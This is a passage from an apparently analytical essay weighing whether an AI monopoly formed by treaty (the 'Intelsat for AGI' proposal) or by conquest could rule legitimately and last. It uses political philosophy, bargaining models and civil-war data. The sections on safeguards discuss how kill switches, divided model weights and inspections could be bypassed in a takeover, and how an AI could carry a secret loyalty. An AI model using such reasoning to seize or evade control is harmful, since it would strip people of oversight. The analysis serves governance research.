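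The argument depends heavily on both sides disliking risk. A government that valued every unit equally would rate the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the equal split, so it would rather race. The two sides must also roughly agree about the odds. If each were 95% confident of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the units, and no division could satisfy them both.

Forethought considers two powers that share future resources, which need not involve an AI monopoly. But states could use the same reasoning to divide the votes and profits of a joint project, as in scenario A. Whether such a treaty counts as an agreement or a conquest could depend on when they sign it. If they signed at even odds, each would give up a real chance of winning, and they would fear each other about equally. If they signed the same treaty once one of them had a 99% chance of winning, the other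 would be accepting whatever the leader allowed.

This helps great powers much more than small states. New Zealand has never had an even chance of winning an AI race, so it can't trade that chance for a fair share. The Netherlands can at least threaten to withhold lithography machines. As a partial remedy, Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI proposes that a group of other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States.

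### Binding people who understand little

The main objection to early bargains is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought takes this seriously, and compares it with the reasons for not letting children take on debt or sign long employment contracts. It also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country might similarly give up its right to develop advanced AI in return for cheap access to today's models.

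Fair terms are possible when nobody knows who will win, but the voucher holders were ruined because they didn't know what the prize was worth. Ideally, states would learn how valuable advanced AI was while the race was still close, and sign then. But the clearest evidence of its value might be one developer pulling far ahead.

Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. People would have to show that they understood a deal before making it. Nobody could stake more than a fixed share of their future resources, such as 10%. Judges, or a future AI model that both sides had agreed on, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew when they made it. Forethought thinks each of these safeguards could fail.

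The cap seems the easiest to apply to states, but it is hard to reconcile with an AI monopoly, because a country that kept 90% of its AI programme would still be a competitor. A test of understanding would be harder to apply, since it isn't clear who could examine a government and forbid it to sign. Cancellation would need a judge whom the project couldn't ignore. It is also unclear whether the stronger side would keep any early bargain.

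Existing treaty law would do little for a state that came to regret signing. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw its consent because of an error about facts it assumed to be true at the time, but not because of a bad forecast. Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances, but only those the parties didn't foresee, and a state that signed a treaty to build superintelligence could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen superintelligence.

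States that want a way out should therefore put one in the treaty. The draft for Intelsat for AGI is explicitly interim and requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A deadline like this limits how long an early mistake can last. But Forethought's paper on early bargains points out that if one side has become much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength, and that both sides may start racing again beforehand to improve their positions.

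## Which kind of monopoly could rule rightfully

A treaty can bind everyone who freely signed it and still leave most of humanity outside. A conqueror can also turn out to govern well. To decide whether an AI monopoly could rule rightfully, it helps to separate three questions:

1. Did the ruler gain power without wronging anyone?
2. Does the ruler have a right to be obeyed?
3. Is the rule good for people?

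How a monopoly gained power does not determine how well it will use it. A developer that sabotaged its rivals might go on to cure most diseases, and a council that every state had freely joined might govern badly.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) explains why the second and third questions are different. Justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better for people than having no state. Legitimacy is a particular state's exclusive right to impose duties on certain people, to have them comply and to use force if they don't. On the view Simmons defends, which he takes from John Locke, legitimacy depends on what has actually happened between that state and those people, so their need for a state doesn't give any particular state the right to rule them.

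Suppose competition to build superintelligence is so dangerous that a single authority should control it. That would justify an AI monopoly, but it wouldn't show that either the winner in scenario B or the states in scenario A should hold it.

Simmons also rejects the view, common among social scientists since Max Weber, that a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe it is. If that were true, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. The winner in scenario B can persuade its rivals' backers to withdraw, so it could perhaps also persuade the public that it deserves to rule.

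### Force and forced promises

In chapter 16 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke rejected Hobbes's view that a promise to a conqueror is binding. He argued that a robber who breaks into my house and makes me sign it over with a dagger at my throat gains no right to it, and that a conqueror gains none either, though he has more followers. Just as someone who takes my horse by force ought to give it back, someone who forces a promise from me ought to release me from it, and if he won't, I may release myself.

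Locke and Hobbes disagree here because Locke believed that natural law protects people's rights even before there is a state, while Hobbes thought that nothing was unjust in the state of nature. Anyone who thinks that governments can wrong one another will probably side with Locke. Modern treaty law also matches Locke's view when a treaty is imposed by unlawful armed force.

The winner in scenario B might have had a good reason to act, for example if a rival was about to release an AI that it couldn't control. Locke gives the victor in a just war complete power over the lives of those who took part in the injustice, but no power over their children or over neighbours who stayed out of it. The victor may take property only as compensation. Locke writes that a war usually destroys a year or two of harvests, which is worth far less than permanent ownership of the land.

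By the same reasoning, the winner could charge the reckless laboratory for the cost of stopping it, but couldn't forbid the laboratory's whole country from ever developing AI. Locke adds that a conqueror gains no power over the people who helped him win, so the winner's engineers and fellow citizens would be as free as before.

This is harder to apply to a developer that simply outgrows its rivals and then keeps newcomers out. Locke says that a man who enters my house peacefully and then keeps me out by force is as bad as one who breaks in. But the house was mine to begin with, whereas it isn't clear that anyone has a right to build the most capable AI. If the technology is dangerous enough, perhaps nobody has that right, including the leader.

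Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), denies that force can create any right. Giving in to force is at most prudent, and prudence isn't a duty. If strength gave a right to rule, that right would pass to whoever became stronger, and people could rightly disobey as soon as it was safe. An AI monopolist might hold power permanently because disobeying it was never safe, but by this argument it would still have no right to rule.

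Rousseau also attacks the bargain behind Hobbes's commonwealth by acquisition, in which the loser gets his life in return for obedience. He argues that soldiers who lay down their arms stop being enemies, so nobody may kill them. The victor is therefore demanding obedience in return for sparing lives he had no right to take. Similarly, a winner that offered to leave a country's power grid running if it closed its AI programme would be demanding the closure in return for not doing something it had no right to do.

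These arguments also limit what states can do by agreement. Rousseau thinks that a contract with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is void, and that parents can't give away their children's freedom. On Simmons's reading of Locke, consent binds people only to a morally acceptable arrangement that leaves them no worse off than in the state of nature. Locke thought that living without a government was better than living under a cruel tyrant whom nobody could challenge. So if the states in scenario A gave their project unlimited power for ever, the treaty would be invalid, even if they signed it freely.

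Rousseau also asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority voting binds people only if everyone has agreed to it beforehand. The founders of Intelsat for AGI would have agreed to their voting rules, so a two-thirds vote could bind a founder that voted against the decision, but not Brazil if Brazil had never joined.

### Hume's reply

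Few governments, if any, are legitimate if legitimacy requires free consent. Hobbes admitted that hardly any state began in a way that could be justified in conscience. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), observed that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest. Even in England's revolution of 1688, a majority of about seven hundred people chose the new monarch for nearly ten million. In democratic Athens, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws ever voted on them.

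Some philosophers say that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume replies that a poor peasant who speaks only one language and lives on daily wages can't really choose to leave. He compares this to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. An AI monopoly would make this problem worse, because even people who could afford to leave and spoke other languages would have no other country to go to.

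Hume thinks we should obey governments because society couldn't survive without them. If someone says we should obey because we promised to, he asks why we should keep our promises. His answer is that society couldn't survive if people broke them. Since both duties have the same basis, we gain nothing by deriving one from the other. Hume still calls consent the best foundation for a government where it exists, but thinks it very rarely does.

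This seems to help the winner in scenario B, who could be owed obedience despite the sabotage. But people already have governments, so the winner would have to show that society needs an AI monopoly as well. That might be true if a race between developers was about to cause a catastrophe. If several developers could compete safely under ordinary regulation, Hume's argument would support obeying the existing governments instead of the winner.

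Hume also gives weight to whoever holds power now, because revolutions cause so much disorder. This counts against a developer attempting a conquest, but it might give everyone else a reason to accept one that had already succeeded.

### Judging by results

As Arneson (2019) explains in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, instrumentalists think a society ought to have whichever available political system would produce the best consequences by impartial moral standards. An undemocratic regime could be right for Canada even if its results were miserable, as long as every alternative would do slightly worse.

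The consequences could include not only welfare but also whether people treat one another as equals. Arneson argues that even then, democracy doesn't always do best. He describes a society like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a permanent Protestant majority uses fair elections to subordinate Catholics. He also imagines a leader with no rivals who keeps everyone else on equal terms.

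An instrumentalist would therefore prefer scenario B if its winner would govern better than the joint project in scenario A. How the monopoly arose would matter only for its effects or as evidence of how the ruler would behave.

But nobody knows the results in advance, and many AI developers think they are more responsible than their competitors. If power rightly belonged to whoever would use it best, each of them would have a reason to try to seize it. An instrumentalist can answer that this is itself a bad result and that a strict rule against seizing power would work out better. That seems right, but it brings the instrumentalist, for different reasons, close to Locke's view of conquest.

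Good results also don't obviously create a right to be obeyed. The best doctor in town would probably make better decisions about my health than I do, but she still needs my permission to operate.

### Living at another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. Pettit calls this domination, and good results don't remove it, because they last only as long as the master wants them to.

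If one company won scenario B and treated everyone generously, everyone would still depend on its goodwill. In scenario A, the founding countries would be better protected if they had vetoes and kill switches. But if Kenya stayed outside, Kenyans would depend on the goodwill of several governments instead of one company. Those governments' promise to respect Kenya's sovereignty would protect Kenyans only if Kenya could enforce it.

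Pettit objects to the amount of unchecked power a ruler has, not to how the ruler got it. A conqueror who gave his subjects real control over him would stop dominating them. Even a joint project created by treaty would begin to dominate its members if they lost control of it.

Some people who write about AI think the wrong happens earlier, when a project gains the power to take over the world. Whatever it intends to do with that power, it has taken away everyone else's say over their future, perhaps very suddenly. That would be illegitimate even if many of them were later glad of the outcome. On this view, an international coalition is better than a single company, but it is still partly illegitimate if its members' citizens don't support it, and their support could be hard to win during a fast intelligence explosion. People who hold this view can accept that such a project might still be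 the least bad option.

They also usually accept gaining influence by persuading people or selling them things. A developer that outgrows everyone else is therefore a difficult case, because it might gain the power to take over the world entirely through honest sales. To be consistent, they would have to say that at some point the developer needs permission to keep growing or has to accept outside control, but it isn't obvious where that point is.

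### People who never signed

Forethought concedes that its list of nine founders for Intelsat for AGI is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI.

Population figures show how unrepresentative it is. In round numbers, the United States has 345 million people, Japan 122 million, Germany 84 million, the United Kingdom 70 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 41 million, Australia 28 million, the Netherlands 18 million and New Zealand 5 million. Together they have about 765 million, or 9% of the world's 8.3 billion.

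The table compares populations with votes. It assumes that every other country keeps to the project's rules, that these countries share the 10% of votes set aside for countries in good standing, and that nobody has yet bought the remaining 23%.

| | Share of humanity | Share of votes | Votes per person, compared with the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 52% | About 110 times as many |
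| Other eight founders | 5% | 15% | About 27 times as many |
| Rest of the world | 91% | 10% | 1 |

If other countries bought all of the remaining 23%, Americans would still have about 34 times as many votes per person as the rest of the world.

Forethought rejects giving each country one vote, partly because about a hundred small countries would then have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It calls that arbitrary and very undemocratic, but its own plan starts with an inequality of about the same size in the other direction. Forethought has a better argument against giving each person one vote. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take control of the project.

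Forethought gives three main reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, though it holds its conclusions weakly:

- **Feasibility.** The United States would have to give up a lot of power in a global democracy. If others insisted on one, it might build AGI alone.
- **Small gains.** Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million. Going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Most of those affected, including future generations, would have no vote in either case.
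- **Support for authoritarian rule.** In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought that a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% agreed.

It may be right to accept an unjust list because it is feasible, but the list would still be unjust. The argument about small gains concerns the range of moral views the project would represent, and each extra person may well add less to that range. But if people have a right to a say over who rules them, someone in Nigeria doesn't lose that right because 765 million people elsewhere already have a say. The survey is relevant to how well a global democracy would govern, but respondents were asked about their own country, not a world AI project, and 31% is still almost a third.

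For everyone outside the agreement, an agreed monopoly may be no different from conquest by a group. Hume says the Achaeans had the freest democracy in the ancient world, yet they forced some cities to join their league. The members' agreement with one another did not count as consent from those cities. Simmons points out that a state can be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others. An agreed monopoly could therefore have a right to rule its members while having only power over everyone else.

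If the United States gained an AI monopoly by conquest, about 96% of humanity would live outside the country that controlled it. Under the Intelsat for AGI treaty, about 91% would still live outside the founding countries. The treaty's bigger advantages are that outsiders could join later and that the founders could restrain one another.

If a company won, even fewer people would have a say. Forethought argues that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, and that corporate boards were not designed to govern such power. At best, power would lie with the company's largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society, and at worst the chief executive could rule alone.

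The founders could reply that they only want to stop outsiders from building something dangerous, not to rule them. This is a strong reply, because people don't need a neighbour's consent to stop him from blowing up the street, but it doesn't give the founders an exclusive right to stop dangerous projects. Simmons notes that, on Robert Nozick's theory of the state, a government imposed purely by force would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects, even if it protected everyone. Likewise, any right the coalition has to stop China's project because it is dangerous would also let China stop the coalition's. To be the only one allowed to build the most capable AI, the coalition would need either China's agreement or good evidence that its own project was much safer.

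### A standard for global institutions

Almost no international body could meet a standard of legitimacy that required everyone's consent. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a more realistic standard for bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO).

They first reject some simpler tests. The consent of states isn't enough, because a dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state to consent would give dictators a veto. The consent of democracies is more valuable, but a weak democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A global democracy isn't possible yet, because no worldwide political community debates common problems.

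Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states that respect people's rights continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution doesn't persistently violate the most basic human rights, it provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and it doesn't depart badly from its own rules and goals.
- Outsiders can get enough information to check all this, and can challenge the institution's goals and whom it answers to.

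Intelsat for AGI would begin with the consent of nine democracies. They would find it harder to keep consenting in any real sense, because a founder that had closed its own AI programme couldn't easily leave. The kill switches would help, since a founder could at least use them to stop the project. Whether the project provided enough benefit would depend on the alternatives. Its claim to rule would be weaker if licensing several developers would work much better.

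The requirement to inform outsiders would probably be the hardest to meet. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer should assume something is wrong. But an AI project has a good reason for secrecy, because others might steal its model weights. The project could let independent inspectors examine its safety tests and publish the reasons for its decisions. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, as it had to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted.

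The winner in scenario B would initially fail the first part of the standard, since no democracy had agreed to its rule, except perhaps its own. It could meet the rest if it respected human rights, did a lot of good and opened itself to criticism. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution can sometimes be legitimate despite a serious failing if the alternatives are bad enough, but the winner would have helped create those alternatives by shutting everyone else down.

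Even a monopoly that met the whole standard might not have a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane say that the usual conception of a state's legitimacy is too strong for global institutions, which generally don't have coercive power. An AI monopoly has coercive power by definition. In this respect it is more like a state than like the WTO, so it should probably have to meet a higher standard.

### Whether a conqueror can become legitimate

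A conqueror could try to become legitimate by asking for people's consent afterwards. Locke allows this but sets demanding conditions. The conquered and their descendants may throw off the government until they are free to choose their rulers, or at least live under settled laws that they or their representatives have freely accepted. They must also have property that nobody can take without their consent.

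The winner in scenario B might hold a worldwide referendum on its rule. The vote would mean very little if the winner intended to stay in power whatever the result. For the vote to count, the winner would first have to give up its ability to ignore a "no", for example by giving other governments control over its data centres. Voters would also need information that the winner hadn't shaped. Simmons says that consent isn't binding if it is unfree or uninformed, and a winner with extremely persuasive AI might be able to get a "yes" from almost anyone.

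Peaceful obedience wouldn't count as consent either. Hume imagines a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years without a revolt, although the people secretly hate him. When the old prince returns, they celebrate. They obeyed both rulers peacefully, so their obedience can't show that they consented to either.

The winner could also give its power back, by publishing its model weights or, as Forethought also suggests, by handing them to political leaders. Publishing the weights would end the monopoly if others could then catch up, so the question of its legitimacy would no longer arise. Handing control to an elected council might instead give the council a right to rule that the winner never had. Either way, the winner would have to give up the means of taking power again, because if it secretly kept a better model, it would still have power over everyone else.

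Finally, the conqueror could wait for people to accept its rule. Hume says that people obey a new government mostly out of fear, but gradually get used to it, until they regard a family of foreign conquerors as their lawful princes. Waiting doesn't always work. The House of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while support for its rivals seemed to grow every day. Locke thinks time alone changes nothing, because the descendants of the conquered inherit the right to throw off the conqueror.

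AI could make Hume's process much faster. If most of the world's farms, hospitals and power stations came to run on the winner's systems, shutting them down after ten years might cause a famine. On Hume's view, people would then have a strong duty to obey the winner. But the winner could create that dependence deliberately, and it seems wrong that a conqueror could earn a right to rule by making himself impossible to remove. People outside a joint project could become just as dependent on it, which is a good reason for a deadline like the one in the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. The sooner governments have to renegotiate, the more likely they are to still be able to refuse safely.

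## Which kind of monopoly would last

A monopoly formed by agreement lasts only if its strongest member would rather stay in it than take it over, while one formed by conquest lasts only if the defeated can't overturn it and the winners don't turn on one another.

### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so there should usually be some way to divide what two sides want that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, since each has a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they understand each other perfectly but cannot rely on a deal because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

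Fearon points out that a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy anyway. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

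Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to ruin a deal. Let B be the value of everything there is to divide. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising side and the other side could each secure by fighting now, and let M₁′ be what the rising side could secure by fighting later. Leaving out Powell's discounting of future gains, the deal fails if

M₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

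The left side is the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties save by not fighting. The rising party can't credibly promise the other more than B − M₁′, because it could later take the rest by force. If B − M₁′ is less than M₂, the other party does better by fighting now.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies. The post puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, and foreign pressure could not hold a country with that advantage to its earlier promises. Other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if they were sure of sharing the benefits, but without such a guarantee they have a reason to attack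 first.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a follower are deciding whether to put their AI programmes into a joint project. Everything they could gain from AI is worth 1, and a fight, whether a war or a campaign of sabotage, would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. These numbers are invented.

Today the leader would win a fight with probability 0.6. It can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and the follower can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better by splitting the gains 60 to 40.

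But after a breakthrough, the leader would win with probability 0.95. It could then expect 0.85 from seizing the project, so it would leave the follower at most 0.15. The follower can get 0.3 by contesting the project now, so it rejects the deal. In Powell's terms, the leader's prospects improve by 0.35, which is more than the surplus of 0.2.

The leader may be sincere when it offers 40%, but the follower can't rely on the offer because nothing would force the leader's current or future government to keep it.

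Safeguards could help by making it harder for the leader to win a later fight:

| Leader's chance of winning after the breakthrough | Least the follower would accept then | Most the leader would leave it then | Would the follower join now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Only if it trusts the leader not to press its advantage |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

If safeguards limit the leader's chance of winning a fight to 0.8, a deal becomes possible. The leader could expect 0.7 from fighting, so it loses nothing by leaving the follower 0.3. But it could also demand more, since the follower would accept 0.1 rather than fight. If safeguards limit the leader's chance to 0.6, the deal is secure, because the follower loses nothing by waiting when it could still get 0.3 by fighting later.

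The leader benefits from these limits too. If the follower contests the project now, the leader can expect only 0.5. If the leader accepts safeguards that hold its chance to 0.8 and leaves the follower 0.3, it keeps 0.7. Fearon makes the same point about rising states, which may want to limit their new strength to avoid an attack. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

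The leader could also pay the follower in advance. Suppose it gave the follower everything the two earned before the breakthrough, and each side would lose a tenth of the remaining value in a fight afterwards. The follower would accept if the period before the breakthrough was worth at least 18% of the total. Anyone who expects superintelligence to create most of the value will think that period is worth much less than that.

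### Small steps and surprise attacks

States that joined a project would hand over chips and model weights, which are themselves sources of power. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant mainly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to a destructive war.

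Handing things over gradually might avoid this. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each transfer changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, if fighting destroyed a fifth of everything at stake, the balance would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war.

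States could hand over their chips in small batches and stop if something went wrong. But an intelligence explosion could be a sudden jump that the states couldn't break into small steps.

Even the secure deal in the example could fail if striking first gave a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim won't be around to retaliate. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.75 if it seized the project by surprise, but only 0.45 if the follower moved first. To prefer peace, the leader would need a share of at least 0.65 and the follower at least 0.45. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole, so no division would satisfy both.

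### Whether the safeguards would hold

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan has four safeguards against an American takeover: divided model weights, kill switches, data centres in several countries and interim terms. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) leaves open whether any technical measure could enforce such a treaty once one member had a decisive strategic advantage. One test of each safeguard, suggested by the worked example, is whether it would make a member that seized the project less likely to win.

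**Divided weights.** Dividing the encrypted weights would protect a model in storage. But the project has to decrypt the weights to use the model, which exposes them to the people who control the building unless the chips can keep them hidden. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so the American government could try to copy the weights while the model was running. It could also train a new model with the chips and engineers it already had, in which case dividing the weights would only delay it.

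A kill switch is useful only if the other founders notice the seizure in time and their signal still reaches the data centre. The host country controls the building, the power lines and the network cables, so it could cut the switch off before doing anything else. A switch that ruins the chips is a much stronger deterrent than one that turns the machines off, which only causes a delay. But a destructive switch would make accidents worse, and a single founder could threaten to use it whenever it lost a vote.

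**Data centres in several countries** are probably the strongest of the four safeguards, since nobody can move a data centre overnight. If the United States took over its half, the other founders would still have the rest. But the treaty divides only the project's own computing power. American companies would presumably keep many chips for running existing models, and their government could take those too. The other founders would also have to agree on a response, while the United States could act alone.

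Putting a time limit on interim terms does not change the odds of winning a fight. The founders might not negotiate the permanent settlement until after the breakthrough. In the worked example, the leader would then leave the follower at most 0.15.

The safeguards don't have to be perfect. Suppose they would either hold the leader's chance of winning at 0.6 or fail completely and leave it at 0.95, and that the two sides would split equally whatever they saved by not fighting. The follower would then get 0.4 if the safeguards worked and 0.05 if they failed, so to expect at least 0.3, it would have to be about 71% confident that they would work. It is hard to see how a government could be that confident in untested safeguards partly controlled by the country they are meant to restrain.

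### What the members would have to verify

To trust the safeguards, each founder would need to know:

- how many advanced chips every other founder has, inside and outside the project
- whether anyone is secretly using them to train a model
- whether anyone has an unauthorized copy of the weights
- whether the kill switches still work.

Counting chips is the easiest part of verification. According to the LessWrong post, analysts can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images and other public information, but it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms they are running. Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the buildings, with equipment that the host hadn't supplied.

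Nobody can prove that a secret copy of a file doesn't exist, so inspectors could look instead for the chips a thief would need to run it. They could also check the kill switches with unannounced tests, though frequent tests would interrupt the project's work.

Inspectors would also have to catch cheating early enough for the other members to respond. Monthly inspections would allow this if a cheating member needed a year to gain a decisive advantage, but a member that needed only three weeks could win between two visits.

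As another safeguard, the post suggests building an AI that refuses to help its host country disempower others. Forethought's draft treaty similarly calls for constraints to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Such an AI might still refuse after being stolen, when the kill switches and divided weights had already failed. But a thief with enough chips and expertise could try to retrain it. The founders would also need a way to check that its builders hadn't given it a secret loyalty.

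### Why a conquest might last longer

The winner in scenario B doesn't need any of these safeguards, because no equal is left to defect and the monopoly can continue even if nobody trusts the winner's promises. The political scientist Harrison Wagner similarly argued that a settlement in a civil war leaves each side able to start fighting again, while a victory destroys the loser's organization.

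But conquest may only move the commitment problem inside the winning side. Powell shows that rival factions within a country, like rival states, can be unable to commit to a future division of power. The executives, officials and generals who won together would have to share control of the AI. If one group expected to control the next model by itself, the others would have a reason to act before that model was ready. Having no foreign enemy might make this worse, since they would no longer need one another for protection.

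Succession is another danger. Hobbes thought a monarch must have the right to choose his successor, because otherwise his death would return his subjects to the state of nature. A company or government that won scenario B would probably have a rule for replacing its leader, but that rule would have been written for an ordinary office, and people might fight much harder over the leadership of an AI monopoly.

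The defeated could also resist. Researchers who lose their data centres still know how to build AI, and as algorithms improve, they would need fewer chips to try again. An agreed monopoly would have this problem too, but its members would have a reason to help look for secret projects. After a conquest, many governments might prefer to hide them.

### Civil wars that ended in settlement or victory

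Research on civil wars offers some evidence about which kind of peace lasts, because former enemies usually have to live under one government afterwards. Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, tested Wagner's argument on 91 civil wars. Settlements did break down more often than victories, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious ones. In those wars, genocide was also more likely after a victory.

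Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, a 2010 article, used a larger set of wars fought between 1940 and 2007. To qualify, a war needed an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, a recognized government on one side, and a weaker side that could still inflict at least 5% of the deaths. The article gives these figures for how often the wars started again:

| How the war ended | Number of wars | Number that resumed | Share |
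|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Victories of both kinds together failed 12% of the time, about half as often as settlements. The difference remained after Toft controlled for the number of deaths, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war was about identity or territory. Toft thinks settlements failed more often because negotiators offered benefits for cooperating but threatened too little punishment for breaking the agreement.

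The settlement figure depends on only five failures, in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If two of those settlements had held, the failure rate would have been 13%, almost the same as for victories.

Joakim Kreutz's briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS (2015) covers 357 endings of civil conflicts, including small conflicts, between 1946 and 2012. Peace lasted ten years after 61% of victories, 48% of peace agreements and 47% of ceasefires. Most often, in 41% of cases, the fighting died down without a clear outcome, and only 31% of those conflicts stayed quiet for ten years.

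Kreutz argues that even the gap between victories and agreements is misleading, because the two follow different kinds of war. Victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and agreements after almost five years, when there was much more destruction to recover from. Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War*, reports a similar pattern in an earlier study of 57 wars. Rebels won 16 of them and governments won 28, and 12 of the rebel victories and 25 of the government victories came within the first five years. So easy wars may tend to end in victory and hard ones in negotiation. This doesn't fully explain away Toft's result, because Toft also tested the length of the war and found that it made no significant difference.

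Later work still mostly finds that peace lasts longer after victories than after settlements, but the evidence is not strong. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017) studied 205 periods of peace since 1990 and found some indication that settlements break down more often, though they had difficulty explaining statistically why peace lasts. *An Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, published by the British government, found that peace lasted especially long after victories by governments, whereas Toft had found this for victories by rebels. Since researchers disagree about which victors keep peace longer, it would be unwise to draw precise lessons for AI.

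### Why settlements fail

Many civil war settlements fail because of the commitment problem. Walter found in *Committing to Peace* that 62% of negotiations between 1940 and 1992 produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains. Kathman and Shannon explain why in a chapter of Mason and Mitchell's *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (2016). Rebels who make peace have to give up their weapons, which shifts power to the government and lets it break its promises. A state that closes its AI programme to join a common project takes the same risk.

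*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, an earlier article by Walter, reported that negotiations always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed if nobody did. This result fits the theory well, though outsiders may choose to guarantee settlements that already look promising, which would exaggerate the effect of outside enforcement.

A worldwide AI monopoly would leave no third party strong enough to enforce its founding treaty. If China stayed outside Intelsat for AGI and kept a strong AI programme, the project wouldn't have a monopoly, but China's presence might discourage the United States from seizing it, since the other founders could turn to China for help.

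Sharing power might partly make up for the missing guarantor. In a study cited by Toft, Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell examined 16 peace agreements signed between 1980 and 1996 and found that peace had the best prospects where former enemies fully kept their promises to share military power. The sample is small, and the sides that kept their promises may already have trusted each other. For an AI project, the closest equivalent would be mixed teams from several countries at every data centre, so that no government could easily use its own people to take one over.

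Victors can share power too. In Kreutz's data, when former rebels joined the government after losing the war, peace lasted at least five years in 22 of 30 cases, or 73%. After peace agreements, it lasted that long in 18 of 24, or 75%. These figures suggest that what the winners do after a war may matter as much as whether it ended in victory or agreement. The winner in scenario B might therefore make its rule last longer by giving its former rivals a real share in running the AI.

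### Unions and revolutions

Germany and Italy were both unified in the nineteenth century by a mixture of war and negotiation. Daniel Ziblatt's *Structuring the State* (2006) asks why Germany became a federation and Italy a centralized state, although in each case one strong state, Prussia or Piedmont, led the unification. Ziblatt argues that the smaller German states had effective governments, so Prussia could leave much of the governing to them. Most of the Italian states had weaker institutions, and Piedmont absorbed them.

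By analogy, a company that won scenario B might find it easier to rule through capable governments than to replace them, but those governments would also be better able to resist it later. Two cases are too few to show which arrangement lasts longer, and both unified states still exist.

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that autocracies born in violent social revolution, such as those in the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, last unusually long. These regimes attack the old order, which provokes powerful enemies. Those that survive the struggle emerge with united leaders, loyal armies and few independent rivals at home. Others fall quickly, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia after Vietnam invaded.

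This is some evidence that rule by conquest can last, but the mechanism may not carry over to AI. Revolutionary leaders stayed united partly because they had fought a long war together. A developer that disabled all its rivals in a few weeks would have no such history, and afterwards it would have no strong enemy to keep its leaders united.

### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

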